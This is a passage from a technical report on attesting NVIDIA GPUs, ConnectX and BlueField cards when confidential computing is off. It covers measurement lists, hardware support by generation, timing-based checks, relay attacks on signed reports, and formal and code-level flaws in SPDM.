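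The ConnectX-9 chain, described in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, is one certificate shorter, so L6 signs the measurements. It also uses a different field number for the hashes. The card repeats the hashes from L5 and L6 at indices 15 and 16, and the public CoRIM includes both, so it doesn't have the gap found in the ConnectX-7 file.

### BlueField-3, the NVLink switch and external chips

All of NVIDIA's network devices with SPDM can answer a BMC over MCTP, but their reports differ.

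NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries, including separate hashes for the PSC, network and Arm firmware. Six other entries are hashes of security settings and rollback counters on the individual card, and none has a reference value. There is no entry for debug tokens. A token might change one of the security settings, but an operator would notice only by comparing the hash with an earlier one from the same card. The description "ARM Firmware" doesn't mention the Arm processors' operating system, so that probably needs a separate check.

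The NVLink 6 switch chip, which connects GPUs directly to each other, produces nearly the same report as the ConnectX-9. The main differences in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* are that the hardware configuration hash has a reference value and index 18 is still reserved.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a GB200 switch tray in which five external root-of-trust chips cover the BMC, a programmable chip (FPGA), the main processor's start-up firmware and two NVSwitch chips. Each protected component has two flash chips with copies of its firmware, and the root of trust reports on both copies and on two copies of its own firmware. The reference file assumes that the copies are identical, so a healthy tray may briefly fail the comparison during an update, when one copy can be newer than the other.

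The external chips accept only certificates from NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026). The ConnectX-7, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 leave additional slots for a customer's own certificates.

### A comparison from AMD

Other manufacturers' cards may report more or less detail than NVIDIA's. AMD published a measurement list in 2023 for the Alveo MA35D, a media accelerator, not a network card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, which AMD bought, lists ten firmware images, including active and backup copies, each with its own hash. But the card cannot sign its measurements and doesn't support CHALLENGE. A BMC can use the hashes to spot an outdated image, but a remote verifier would have to trust the BMC and everything between it and the card.

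The Alveo also rejects a request for all measurements at once, so the BMC must request them one at a time. The card reports SHA-384 as its measurement hash but calculates the hashes with SHA3-384. Both produce 48 bytes, so a program that hashed a firmware file with the reported function would get a value of the right length that never matched the card's.

SPDM support alone does not guarantee that a network card signs its measurements, that the manufacturer explains each measurement index, or that the manufacturer publishes reference values for each firmware release. An operator with cards from Broadcom, Intel or AMD should therefore check all three.

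### What the card's firmware can reach

During training, the GPUs calculate gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. Servers combine their gradients over the network, so these pass through the cards. Some training methods also split the model's parameters across servers and exchange those over the network too. Malicious firmware in a card could copy this data, delay it or change it. Packet checksums offer little protection against the sending card, because it can alter the data and then calculate a matching checksum. If the GPU or the host encrypted the data before it reached the card, the firmware couldn't copy it in readable form and changes could be detectable, but a job with CC mode off may not use encryption.

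In the DGX B300, separate network devices handle storage traffic, which may include checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. An operator who wants to protect checkpoints therefore has to attest those devices as well as the eight ConnectX-8 cards.

The card also reads and writes memory directly, without the host's processor copying each byte. The host can restrict this with an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the addresses each device can reach. That would stop a card from searching the rest of the host's memory. The IOMMU can't protect the buffers the training job has opened to the card, including any in GPU memory, because the card needs them to do its work.

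Secure firmware makes such an attack difficult. The card accepts an update only if it has a valid signature, fits the card's model and is not on a list of forbidden versions. An attacker would need a signing key or a vulnerability in approved firmware. According to NVIDIA's update manual, operators can also put their own public keys into a firmware image and sign it themselves. They then have to guard their signing key, and may need their own reference values if the added keys change the hash.

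### What the report leaves out

The ConnectX-9 list has no entry for the traffic a card carries, the connections it has open or the rules it applies to packets. Software on the host can install such rules while the card is running, for example to drop certain packets or copy them to another destination. Installing these rules doesn't change the firmware's hash. The list also has no separate entry for programs that users load onto the card's programmable engine.

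An operator therefore has to check these things by other means, such as the host's record of the rules it has installed. Reading the rules from the card itself would be stronger evidence, since a compromised host could falsify its record. But secure firmware blocks NVIDIA's diagnostic tool for reading them unless a customer support token is used. On a ConnectX-9, using a token would set the bits at index 14 and make the card fail attestation.

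## Which hardware generations can do this, and what is left for older GPUs?

NVIDIA documents that Blackwell GPUs and their successors, Vera Rubin, can provide signed firmware evidence with confidential computing (CC) mode off. Hopper GPUs can attest with CC mode on. Among NVIDIA's network cards, attestation support starts with the ConnectX-7.

Intel (2026) lists the H100 (Hopper) and B200 (Blackwell) as supported by its verification service in CC mode. NVIDIA's Corelib page lists only Blackwell. NVIDIA's monitoring service for GPU clusters, Fleet Intelligence, offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, and only for servers with CC mode off. The Fleet Intelligence software depends on Corelib, so Corelib probably works on Vera Rubin too and its page is out of date.

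The evidence for Ampere, the A100's generation, comes from a 2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, and from Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2024) listed only two network cards, the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3. Later versions of the documentation added the ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9.

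| Generation | SPDM present | Evidence with CC mode on | Evidence with CC mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Turing | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Ampere | Proof of concept: *About SPDM and Attestation*, 2024 | A100 preview only: Microsoft, before Hopper's confidential computing | Not documented |
| Hopper | Yes: NVIDIA, 2023 | Yes: Intel, June 2026 | Not offered by Fleet Intelligence: NVIDIA, 2026 |
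| Blackwell | Yes: NVIDIA, 2026 | Yes: Intel, June 2026 | Yes: NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Vera Rubin | Probably, since it attests: NVIDIA, 2026 | Probably, since NVIDIA advertises a CC mode for it | Yes: NVIDIA, 2026 |
| ConnectX-6 | Not documented | No such mode | Not documented |
| ConnectX-7 | Yes: NVIDIA, January 2025 | No such mode | Yes: NVIDIA, from firmware 28.38 |
| ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 | Yes: NVIDIA, version 5.0 | No such mode | Yes: NVIDIA, version 5.0 |
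| BlueField-2 | Not documented | No such mode | Not documented |
| BlueField-3 | Yes: NVIDIA, January 2025 | No such mode | Yes: NVIDIA, version 6.0 |
| AMD Instinct | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Hardware listed as "not documented" may still support SPDM. For example, AMD publishes an SPDM guide for its Alveo media card, and its Instinct GPUs may support SPDM without a public guide.

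A hardware root of trust doesn't guarantee attestation, as the ConnectX-6 row shows. NVIDIA advertises one in the ConnectX-6 Dx, where it supports secure boot and secure updates. Those features only check signatures, using an NVIDIA public key that can be the same on every card, whereas attestation requires the card to sign evidence with its own private key. Some ConnectX-6 Dx models ship without even secure boot, according to NVIDIA's list of part numbers.

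### Ampere's proof of concept

The A100 is the hardest GPU to classify. It had a confidential mode called Ampere Protected Memory, which Microsoft offered in a private preview on virtual machines with up to four A100s. According to Microsoft, NVIDIA gave the GPU's root of trust a unique identity and a certificate during manufacturing. The root of trust measured the firmware at boot, and the SEC2 security processor signed reports with a fresh attestation key.

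That closely matches the H100, but NVIDIA presents the on-die root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper. NVIDIA says Volta introduced firmware authentication, and Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately makes a chip malfunction. The V100, a Volta GPU, should therefore refuse altered firmware, but it has no documented way to prove which of NVIDIA's releases it is running.

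The two accounts may differ because NVIDIA counted only features it had finished and released. The forum reply supports this, since it describes Ampere's SPDM as a proof of concept that led up to Hopper. Either way, an A100 owner has no documented NVIDIA tool for collecting this evidence with CC mode off. The disagreement would matter if NVIDIA added one, because an A100 with a factory key would already have the part that is hardest to add.

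### Hopper with the mode off

The H100 has a private key in its fuses, boot code in read-only memory and firmware that answers SPDM requests. Switching CC mode off doesn't remove any of these, but it may disable attestation, because NVIDIA says no feature specific to confidential computing is active with it off. If it does, the obstacle is probably in the firmware and drivers, and NVIDIA might be able to remove it with an update.

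Until then, an operator could in principle switch an H100 to CC mode for a check:

1. The host turns CC mode on and resets the GPU, which clears its memory.
2. A confidential virtual machine collects a report and sends it to the verifier.
3. The host turns CC mode off, resets the GPU again and returns it to normal work.

This requires a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines. The report would cover the VBIOS and fuses, but the driver reloads the firmware it supplies after the second reset. A dishonest host could load different firmware at that point, or replace the VBIOS with another NVIDIA-signed version between the resets. The procedure suits an operator who wants to find cards with tampered or outdated flash during maintenance and trusts the host in the meantime.

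### Can the BMC of an H100 server ask instead?

A BMC doesn't depend on the GPU driver, so it might be able to read the GPU's measurements whatever mode the GPU is in. The BMC can reach the GPU, since NVIDIA lets administrators switch CC mode through the BMC. But NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published an example of an HGX or DGX H100 BMC reading a GPU's measurements, with CC mode on or off. The sample target in NVIDIA's instructions, HGX_IRoT_NIC_0, is a network card.

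An owner can find out whether a server's GPUs support SPDM attestation outside CC mode by requesting the list at /redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity from the server's BMC. If the list includes the GPUs, the owner can turn CC mode off and request signed measurements with a new nonce.

The name of the entry would matter because NVIDIA uses IRoT for an internal root of trust and ERoT for an external one. An ERoT entry for a GPU would refer to a separate chip on the board, and that chip's report might not cover the firmware that the driver loads later.

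### Why an update cannot supply the missing parts

An older GPU with no factory key would still need a private key from somewhere, even if NVIDIA wrote new firmware for it that could answer every SPDM request.

NVIDIA could put the same key in every copy of the firmware. Encryption would make the key hard to extract, but one successful extraction would let an attacker impersonate every GPU of that model. Alternatively, each GPU could generate its own key and store it in flash. NVIDIA would then have to decide which keys to certify, but every certification request would arrive through a host, and a program imitating a GPU could send the same request.

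Whatever firmware ran next could also read the stored key unless the hardware could block access to it, so the GPU would lack DICE's protection against a forged hash. Storing the measuring code in flash creates a similar problem, because an attacker who can replace the firmware can also replace the code that measures it.

The H100 and ConnectX-7 avoid this because their keys depend on secrets the manufacturer installed, and because fixed code runs first. NVIDIA certifies a ConnectX-7 during production, and an update can't certify a card that has already left the factory.

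A firmware update to an older GPU could still provide a weaker form of attestation. An operator could install the new firmware in a controlled room, have the GPU generate a key pair, and record the public key. Later signatures would show that the responder had the private key. This would expose a simple swap of one card for another, but not malicious firmware that had copied the private key.

### How the ConnectX-7 gained its measurements

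Where the hardware is ready, attestation can arrive long after the product does. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* and its measurement lists show the steps:

| Firmware | Change |
|---|---|
| 28.33.2028 | First release, with no attestation among the listed features |
| 28.33.4030 | The card answers five SPDM requests, including those for certificates |
| 28.35.2000 | The card accepts GET_MEASUREMENTS before CHALLENGE |
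| 28.38 | First documented list of measurements, with five hashes |
| Releases after April 2025 | The list gains its own version number and the device identity |
| 28.47.1026 | The list gains the status of debug tokens |

With release 28.33.4030, a BMC could download the card's certificates but couldn't make the card prove it held the matching key. The card replied to CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS with RESPONSE_NOT_READY, the error for a device that needs more time, so a program that followed the protocol might have kept retrying even though this firmware could never answer. It is unclear from the notes which release first returned measurements, but 28.35.2000 evidently returned them.

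The feature worked only on cards with secure firmware and production certificates, so two ConnectX-7 cards with the same firmware version could differ in whether they supported it. An owner should check for a certificate chain before assuming that an update will help.

The last row also means that newer ConnectX-7 firmware should report debug tokens, which NVIDIA's measurement list still describes as a future feature. NVIDIA's release note refers to version 1.2.0 of the SPDM specification. That must be a mistake, because on the page it links to, 1.2.0 is the version of the measurement list, and the card uses SPDM 1.1.

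BlueField-3 followed a similar course. NVIDIA listed it as supporting SPDM in January 2025, but version 5.0 of its documentation still had a notice above the card's measurement list that support would come in a future release. Version 6.0 has the same list without the notice.

### Version strings and flash images

For a GPU without signed evidence, the easiest substitute is the firmware version its driver reports. An operator can collect it from thousands of servers in minutes and find most cards that missed an update. But a malicious host or malicious firmware can report any version. Comparing the driver's report with the BMC's inventory would expose a host that falsifies only the driver's report, but not firmware that gives both the same false version.

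Hashing the flash contents can be a stronger check because the hash covers every byte, but only if the operator can trust how the chip is read. If a program on the host reads the flash, a dishonest host can substitute a clean image, and firmware that controls access to the flash can return a clean copy of itself. An engineer can avoid both problems by switching the server off and connecting a separate reader to the flash chip. Faking the result would then require tampering with the chip or its wiring.

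Even an accurate reading of the flash must be compared with a reference. NVIDIA's reference values don't work for this because they apply to signed measurements, not raw flash images. The flash can also contain board-specific data, such as a serial number, so two unmodified cards may have different hashes. The best reference is probably a copy the operator made when the card arrived, although it can't reveal earlier tampering. The encryption NVIDIA introduced with Turing and Ampere still allows hashing, but it prevents engineers from inspecting the code to see what changed.

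Reflashing skips the comparison and overwrites the existing firmware. An external programmer writes to the chip directly, but malicious firmware that handles its own update could discard the new image and report the new version number. A dishonest host could also skip the update and report success, or restore the old image afterwards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) includes VBIOS flashing among the things an attacker who controls the host may do. Even with secure boot, such an attacker might install an old signed image.

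None of these methods covers the firmware that the driver loads, but an operator can handle that separately by starting the host from a known disk image with a clean driver. An external programmer and a clean host are the most convincing combination for an operator who controls the building but distrusts a GPU's history, for example after buying it second-hand. This combination is slow because someone has to open every server.

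### A separate chip on the board

An external root of trust can check a GPU's flash without anyone opening the server. According to Gu and colleagues, H100 boards that have one use Microchip's CEC1736 controller, which checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor before that processor's boot ROM checks it again.

Some external chips, such as those on NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, can also sign reports. The protected component needs no key of its own, which makes this design attractive for older hardware. However, the chip must be able to read the flash and control when the component starts, so the board's designer has to include it. An owner of older GPUs should ask the server maker whether the board has such a chip and whether it signs measurements or only blocks bad firmware.

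A dishonest host can't forge the chip's signature, but the signature identifies the chip, not the GPU. Someone with physical access could leave the chip attached to a clean flash and start the GPU from another one. An attacker could also take control of the GPU after start-up, through driver-loaded firmware or a bug, while the chip continued to report a clean flash.

### SAGE: timing instead of a key

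Software-based attestation needs no key in the hardware. A verifier sends a random challenge, and a program on the device uses it to compute a checksum over its own code. An attacker who alters the program can still get the right checksum by reading from a clean copy, but this takes extra instructions, so the verifier also checks how long the answer took. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes two early schemes of this kind, SWATT and Pioneer. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for the A100.

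1. A verifier starts inside SGX, a protected environment on some Intel processors, in the same server as the GPU.
2. It loads the checksum program onto the GPU and sends a different challenge to each of the 108 multiprocessors, the units that do the GPU's arithmetic.
3. The program keeps every multiprocessor busy, to leave no spare capacity for an attacker's code. It reads its own code in an unpredictable order, so an attacker has to intercept every read.
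4. The verifier computes the same checksum and accepts the GPU if the answer is right and on time.
5. The verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key. The checksum program then hashes the user's program and, if the verifier approves the hash, starts it.

In the main test, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds over 100 runs. The researchers set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

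0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

They then inserted a single instruction that does nothing. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds and the minimum was 0.4966, so the verifier would have detected the change, though the smallest margin was only 0.2 milliseconds.

This version left out one of SAGE's defences, code that rewrites itself as it runs. The full design uses it to stop an attacker from running altered code in one part of memory while computing the checksum over an intact copy in another. With that addition, the A100 reached only 75 per cent of its peak speed because it often had to wait for new instructions, and an attacker could use the idle time. An extra inner loop restored peak speed, but the Intel processor then needed 39 minutes to check a 12-second run. Ivanov and colleagues considered that impractical and suggested that GPU makers could do better with their knowledge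 of the hardware.

SAGE's checksum covers the program on the multiprocessors, unlike SPDM, which can cover the firmware on the GPU's control processors. SAGE also assumes that the GPU's hardware and NVIDIA's driver are trustworthy. Malicious firmware could let the check finish and then change the job's data in memory. It might also raise the clock speed, which the verifier has to know in advance. A clock 0.3 per cent faster than expected would bring the average run with the extra instruction back within the limit.

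A dishonest host could forward the challenge to a faster GPU. SAGE assumes that the verifier tests the fastest GPU in the server first, and relies on network delay to reveal a GPU outside the server. In a training cluster, that delay can be a few microseconds, too short to offset the roughly 5 milliseconds that a 1 per cent faster GPU saves on a half-second run. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the run until the time limit is tighter than the network delay, but this would require far steadier timing than they measured.

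Few A100 clusters could use SAGE as it stands. It needs SGX, which the AMD processors in NVIDIA's A100 server, the DGX A100, don't offer. The verifier also has to repeat the procedure for each new program, and the prototype doesn't support machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow, which divide their work between the host and the GPU. SAGE is better suited to a single sensitive calculation, which it barely slows once the check is over. A large matrix multiplication took about 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE.

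The same timing method could in theory test a GPU's firmware. Ivanov and colleagues cite VIPER, a 2011 project that applied the method to peripheral firmware. But the checksum program would have to run on the GPU's control processors, and where those accept only NVIDIA-signed code, only NVIDIA could provide the program.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Timing can also help identify the GPU itself. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of memory. The resulting pattern depends on the chip's layout, and a customer who rents the GPU can measure it without administrator rights.

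Memory access timing differs clearly between the generations. The V100 behaved as a single memory domain. The H200, a Hopper GPU, split into two groups of 66 multiprocessors, and an access that crossed between them took 31 extra clock cycles. The B200 split into two groups of 74, matching the two dies in its package, and crossing took 30 extra cycles. A provider that rented out a V100 as an H200 would have to fake this pattern as well as the model name.

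The evidence for recognising an individual GPU is weaker. The pattern on an RTX 5090 stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load, and a classifier distinguished it from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder claim that two GPUs of the same model also differ. An operator who wants to detect whether someone has swapped one A100 for another would first need to test this on A100s.

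Nothing in the GPU signs these timings, so a host that controls the driver could replace them with timings recorded from the expected card. The method also doesn't verify firmware, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. A genuine V100 with malicious firmware could produce a normal pattern.

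## When can a validly signed report mislead?

A valid signature shows only that a particular key signed particular bytes. A report can pass every cryptographic check even though the firmware has a known vulnerability, the device is in another building, or the code in memory no longer matches the reported hash. Signed measurements are still much better evidence than a version string or a timing test.

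### Old firmware with a good signature

NVIDIA signs every release, including those that later turn out to be vulnerable, and a GPU with an old release can match that release's reference values. Several defences address this, and each leaves a gap:

| Defence | Who applies it | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security version | The verifier | Releases from before the last security fix | Vulnerable releases, if the manufacturer didn't raise the number with the fix |
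| Rollback protection | The device | Installation of releases below the device's own minimum | Old releases, until someone raises the minimum |
| Withdrawn reference values | The manufacturer and the verifier | Releases the manufacturer no longer accepts | Withdrawn releases, if the verifier has an old copy of the list |
| Revoked certificates | The manufacturer and the verifier | Devices whose keys have leaked | Leaks that nobody has noticed |

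Suppose releases 10 and 11 have security version 4, and release 12 has security version 5 because it fixed a vulnerability. A rule that requires security version 5 or higher rejects the first two releases and needs no change when release 13 arrives.

The minimum firmware version that a device enforces tends to lag behind newer releases. A manufacturer has reason to raise it slowly, because raising it prevents operators from returning to an earlier release if the new one has a fault. Until the minimum is raised, only the verifier's policy can catch a downgrade that the device still allows.

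Gu and colleagues describe a certificate chain in which one certificate covers a whole GPU model. If its key leaked, NVIDIA would have to either leave the certificate valid or revoke it and cause every healthy GPU of that model to be rejected. Checking for revocation also depends on a network connection that an attacker might block. A verifier that treats no response as "not revoked" loses the protection, while one that treats it as a failure can stop a cluster whenever the revocation service is down. A grace period of perhaps a day is a reasonable compromise.

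Verifiers need to remove old firmware hashes from their lists even after every server has the update. In the DICE scheme, the signing key depends on the firmware's hash, so an update changes the key. But someone who copied the old key through a bug in the old firmware can still sign reports with it on any computer. The certificate for that key contains the old hash, so a verifier will accept those reports until it removes that hash from its list.

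None of this helps before somebody discovers the vulnerability. Until then, the firmware meets even the strictest policy.

### A good report from the wrong device

A nonce proves that a report is recent, but not where it came from. In a relay attack, a dishonest server forwards the verifier's request to another server, where a healthy GPU signs the right nonce and returns good measurements. The first server then presents that report as its own.

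The TEE.fail project, disclosed in October 2025, showed that this works against real services. It mainly targeted the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD processors, which protect confidential virtual machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The device's parts, mostly second-hand, cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier setup. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data produces the same encrypted pattern each time. The researchers used these patterns to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine with fully up-to-date status. With that key, they could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

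A validly signed report can mislead when it comes from a different computer than the one being checked. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines, passed NVIDIA attestation this way while their workloads ran unprotected. The attack used a genuine NVIDIA report, so it didn't require extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that this worked because NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a specific virtual machine.

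This attack is easier when the GPU's confidential computing (CC) mode is off. In CC mode, the tenant's code runs in a protected virtual machine and deals with the GPU directly. That code would not normally accept a report borrowed from another GPU, which is why the researchers first had to defeat the processor's attestation. With CC mode off, there is no protected code between the host and the verifier, so a dishonest administrator could forward the request with ordinary software, without touching the hardware.

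A fix for the processors seems unlikely soon. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors. They instead suggest checking the hardware's location and using lists of approved processors.

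#### A list of expected devices

A similar list would suit a GPU cluster. When a server arrives, the operator records each device's identifier along with its server and slot. The verifier then accepts a report for slot 3 of server 12 only if it comes from the device recorded for that slot. The operator needs a trustworthy way to compile the list, such as a supervised installation.

This works well against an outsider who has remotely tampered with a GPU's firmware. The tampered GPU can't produce a good report, and a report from any other GPU has the wrong identifier.

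Registering each GPU to a slot works less well against the cluster's owner, who could move the GPU registered to slot 3 to a back room, where it would continue to answer for that slot, and install a different GPU in its place. But each substitution ties up one healthy GPU. In a cluster of 8,000 GPUs, the owner could afford to hide 20 substitutions this way, but hiding 4,000 would require 4,000 spare healthy GPUs. The verifier should query all the devices at about the same time so that one GPU can't answer for several slots in turn.

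#### Names in certificates and the BMC's wiring

Device names in certificates help the host more than a remote verifier. In *PCI/CMA* (Wunner, 2026), the host compares the certificate with the card's own registers, and a remote verifier has to trust the host to do this honestly.

The BMC can supply information about the server's layout. If one of its management wires, which bypass the host's operating system, runs to a particular slot, a report that arrives over that wire should come from the card in that slot. The verifier still has to trust the BMC's firmware, which a separate root-of-trust chip can measure on some servers. A report from that chip supports the BMC's layout information, which in turn supports the location of each card.

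A validly signed report could still come from the wrong device in two ways. Someone with physical access could attach the wire to something else, or a network card with malicious firmware could forward the request to a card in another machine over its own network connection. Checking the answer against the list of expected devices would reveal the forwarding, because the answer would carry the other card's identifier.

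#### Evidence that ties a report to its host

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) builds a stronger link for confidential virtual machines by combining the processor's attestation with evidence from the platform's TPM. The two must agree about what the virtual machine booted, so a report from another machine doesn't match. The paper proves that this prevents relaying even if the host's software is malicious.

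Proof of Cloud requires trust in both the processor's manufacturer and the company that runs the data centre. This suits a customer who trusts a large cloud provider's buildings but worries that a report might come from a machine outside them. It doesn't suit an outsider who wants to check the company running the data centre, because the check would depend on trusting that company.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a secret specific to each machine, from which two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same key. A program on another machine derives a different key. The program that produces the evidence encrypts the nonce with its key, and the other program tries to decrypt the nonce. If someone has forwarded the request to another machine, decryption fails. To use this method, a GPU would need to share a comparable secret with its host.

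The IETF-hosted draft by Kostal and colleagues addresses the same problem, but only for confidential GPUs. It applies when the relying party must verify that the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs are cryptographically bound together.

With CC mode off, the host's boot record is the nearest substitute for proof that a report came from a local card. If the TPM shows that the host started approved software, and that software sends requests only to local cards, the operator has some reason to believe that the report came from one of them. The argument fails if someone alters the software after start-up.

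#### Can response times reveal a relay?

Forwarding a request adds a delay, but the delay can be hard to detect because signing is slow and its duration varies. If GPUs of one model take between 5 and 7 milliseconds to sign, the verifier has to allow 7, which leaves 2 milliseconds for a relay to a GPU that signs in 5. Light travels about 400 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, enough for a round trip to a GPU 200 kilometres away. A time limit could therefore rule out a relay to a GPU on another continent, but not to one in the next rack.

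Alpay and Alpay add a location check to their method of identifying GPUs by memory timing. They note that people with a motive can evade location estimates based on network delay.

### Firmware that changes after its measurement

NVIDIA says attestation of its network devices provides assurance that a device has the expected firmware "running on it". Measurements taken at start-up support a slightly weaker claim, because each hash describes the code as it was just before it began to run.

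If an attacker uses a bug to overwrite part of the firmware in memory after the device has hashed it, the stored hash and the DICE key stay the same, so the device can still produce a valid report.

Devices that recompute their measurements for every request may detect more changes, depending on what they read. A new hash of the flash contents misses a change that exists only in memory. A new hash of memory can detect that change, but if the altered firmware computes the hash, it can return the old value. A hash computed by a separate processor on the chip, with its own access to that memory, would be harder to fake.

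Even a perfect hash of the code would miss some attacks. Firmware also keeps data in memory, including the addresses that determine which piece of code runs next. An attacker who changes those addresses can run existing code in a harmful order without altering any instructions.

Hardware that makes code read-only after loading prevents the simplest of these changes. Resetting the device removes any changes that exist only in memory, and the operator can then collect a report before starting the next job. But the bug remains, so the attacker may be able to exploit it again soon afterward. A reset is therefore most useful when combined with an update that fixes the bug.

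Repeated checks are more effective against changes that do alter the measurements. For instance, a host could load approved GPU firmware for the morning's check and replace it in the afternoon. If the unapproved firmware is present for a fraction f of the time, the chance that at least one of k independent, randomly timed checks catches it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.1 and 20 checks, this comes to about 88 per cent. The host must not be able to predict the checks. The deadline for a reply must also be shorter than the time it takes to restore the approved firmware, or the host could do so after receiving the request.

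### What have formal proofs shown about SPDM?

The problems so far would exist even if SPDM itself were flawless. Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Aurora Naska of the CISPA research centre looked for flaws in the protocol using Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. The user describes each protocol step as a rule and states a property that should always hold. Tamarin then searches for a proof or a counterexample, but may find neither. It assumes an attacker who can read, drop, change and insert any message but cannot break the cryptography.

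Cremers, Dax and Naska presented their first analysis, *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, in 2023. It covered version 1.2.1. The full protocol was too large for the tool, so they built four models. One covered attestation, and the others covered three ways to set up an encrypted session: with certificates, with public keys both sides already have, and with a secret key both sides already share.

The most relevant result here concerns measurements. In simplified form, the property is:

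Received(data, public key) at time i ⇒ Sent(data, matching private key) at some time t < i

If a requester accepts signed measurements under an honest device's key, a device with that key sent the same measurements earlier. Tamarin proved this in six seconds, using four intermediate results that the researchers supplied. The model left out unsigned measurements because nothing authenticates them. It also used a single certificate authority that certified devices directly, instead of a certificate chain.

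The property concerns only what happens to the data between the device and the requester, so the device could send a false hash, or be in the wrong server, without violating it. Cremers and colleagues say that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices.

They also found no need for the CHALLENGE that DMTF recommends sending before requesting measurements. But in version 1.1, CHALLENGE helps to detect downgrade attacks, and they left a detailed analysis of those attacks for later work.

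#### The attack that appeared in the full model

Modeling each SPDM mode separately can't reveal an attack that uses parts of two modes. Cremers, Dax and Naska therefore combined the modes into one model in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), with 71 rules and no limit on the number of devices or sessions. They expected to prove SPDM secure, but the Tamarin prover found a critical attack.

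An attacker with no secret keys can begin a session in the certificate mode and finish it in the shared-secret mode. The device then uses the temporary keys it has already agreed on with the attacker as if they came from the shared secret, and accepts the attacker as a holder of that secret. Researchers confirmed the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation of SPDM, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

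The attack makes the device misidentify the requester, but it doesn't let anyone forge the device's measurements. NVIDIA's network devices should not be exposed to it, since their listed commands include none for opening a session. The attack could be more serious on a device that lets authenticated requesters change its certificates or settings.

To fix this, the device records which mode a session began in and rejects a final message from the other mode. DMTF patched libspdm about two months after the report and added the rule to the standard. With that rule in the model, Tamarin proved that measurements arrive unaltered, that both sides authenticate correctly in all three modes, and that session keys stay secret. The main proofs took under three hours in total.

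NIST's vulnerability database attributes the flaw to libspdm and not to the specification, but Cremers and colleagues found that the specification's text also allowed the attack. DMTF later changed that text, which supports their finding.

Several weaknesses remained after the repair. Manufacturers can add their own SPDM requests, and a badly designed request that reuses the protocol's keys could undo the proven guarantees. The rules on who may install new certificates on a device are also loose. A verifier that expects NVIDIA's certificate should therefore check that the device's certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root.

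A third weakness affects requesters that store certificate chains to save time. An implementation may check a certificate's validity only when first storing it, then keep using the certificate after it expires. An operator who reuses a stored chain should still check expiry and revocation before each use.

### Bugs in libspdm

Code that implements a sound protocol can still have bugs. Many products may share code from DMTF's *libspdm*, which supports versions 1.0 to 1.4 of the standard, so a single bug could affect devices from several manufacturers.

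In June 2026, CVELogic's *dmtf libspdm CVE Vulnerabilities* listed two flaws in the library, both from 2023. One allows the attack that Tamarin found. The other, which DMTF fixed in version 2.3.3, concerns the time limit for cryptographic requests, which a device announces as an exponent. According to *CVE-2023-32690*, an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the requester stored this exponent without checking it and later used it to calculate how long to wait.

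An exponent of 64 sets the limit to 2⁶⁴ microseconds, which doesn't fit in a 64-bit number, so the calculation goes wrong. A malicious card could therefore cause trouble for the host checking it. INCIBE gives the flaw a score of 7.5, while CVELogic's highest score for it is 5.7.

For requesters without the patch, the suggested workaround is to stop communicating with any device whose exponent is 64 or more. This prevents the faulty calculation, but an exponent of 40 would still be accepted and would give the device almost 13 days to answer. A program that checks thousands of cards should set its own time limit of a few seconds.

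A list of only two entries in three years doesn't show that SPDM code is generally safe, because it covers one library. Manufacturers can modify DMTF's library or write their own, and outsiders can't easily inspect the SPDM code inside a closed GPU or network card.

### One company in every role

For its own devices, NVIDIA issues the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and offers the online verifier. A mistake or a theft could affect each role differently:

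| NVIDIA's role | What could go wrong | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | A program obtains a valid certificate and poses as a GPU | An operator with a list of expected devices |
| Signing firmware | Devices accept harmful firmware | Someone who reviews the code |
| Publishing reference values | Verifiers approve harmful firmware | Customers who compare the values they received |
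| Running NRAS | The service approves a device that should fail | An operator who checks the same evidence locally |

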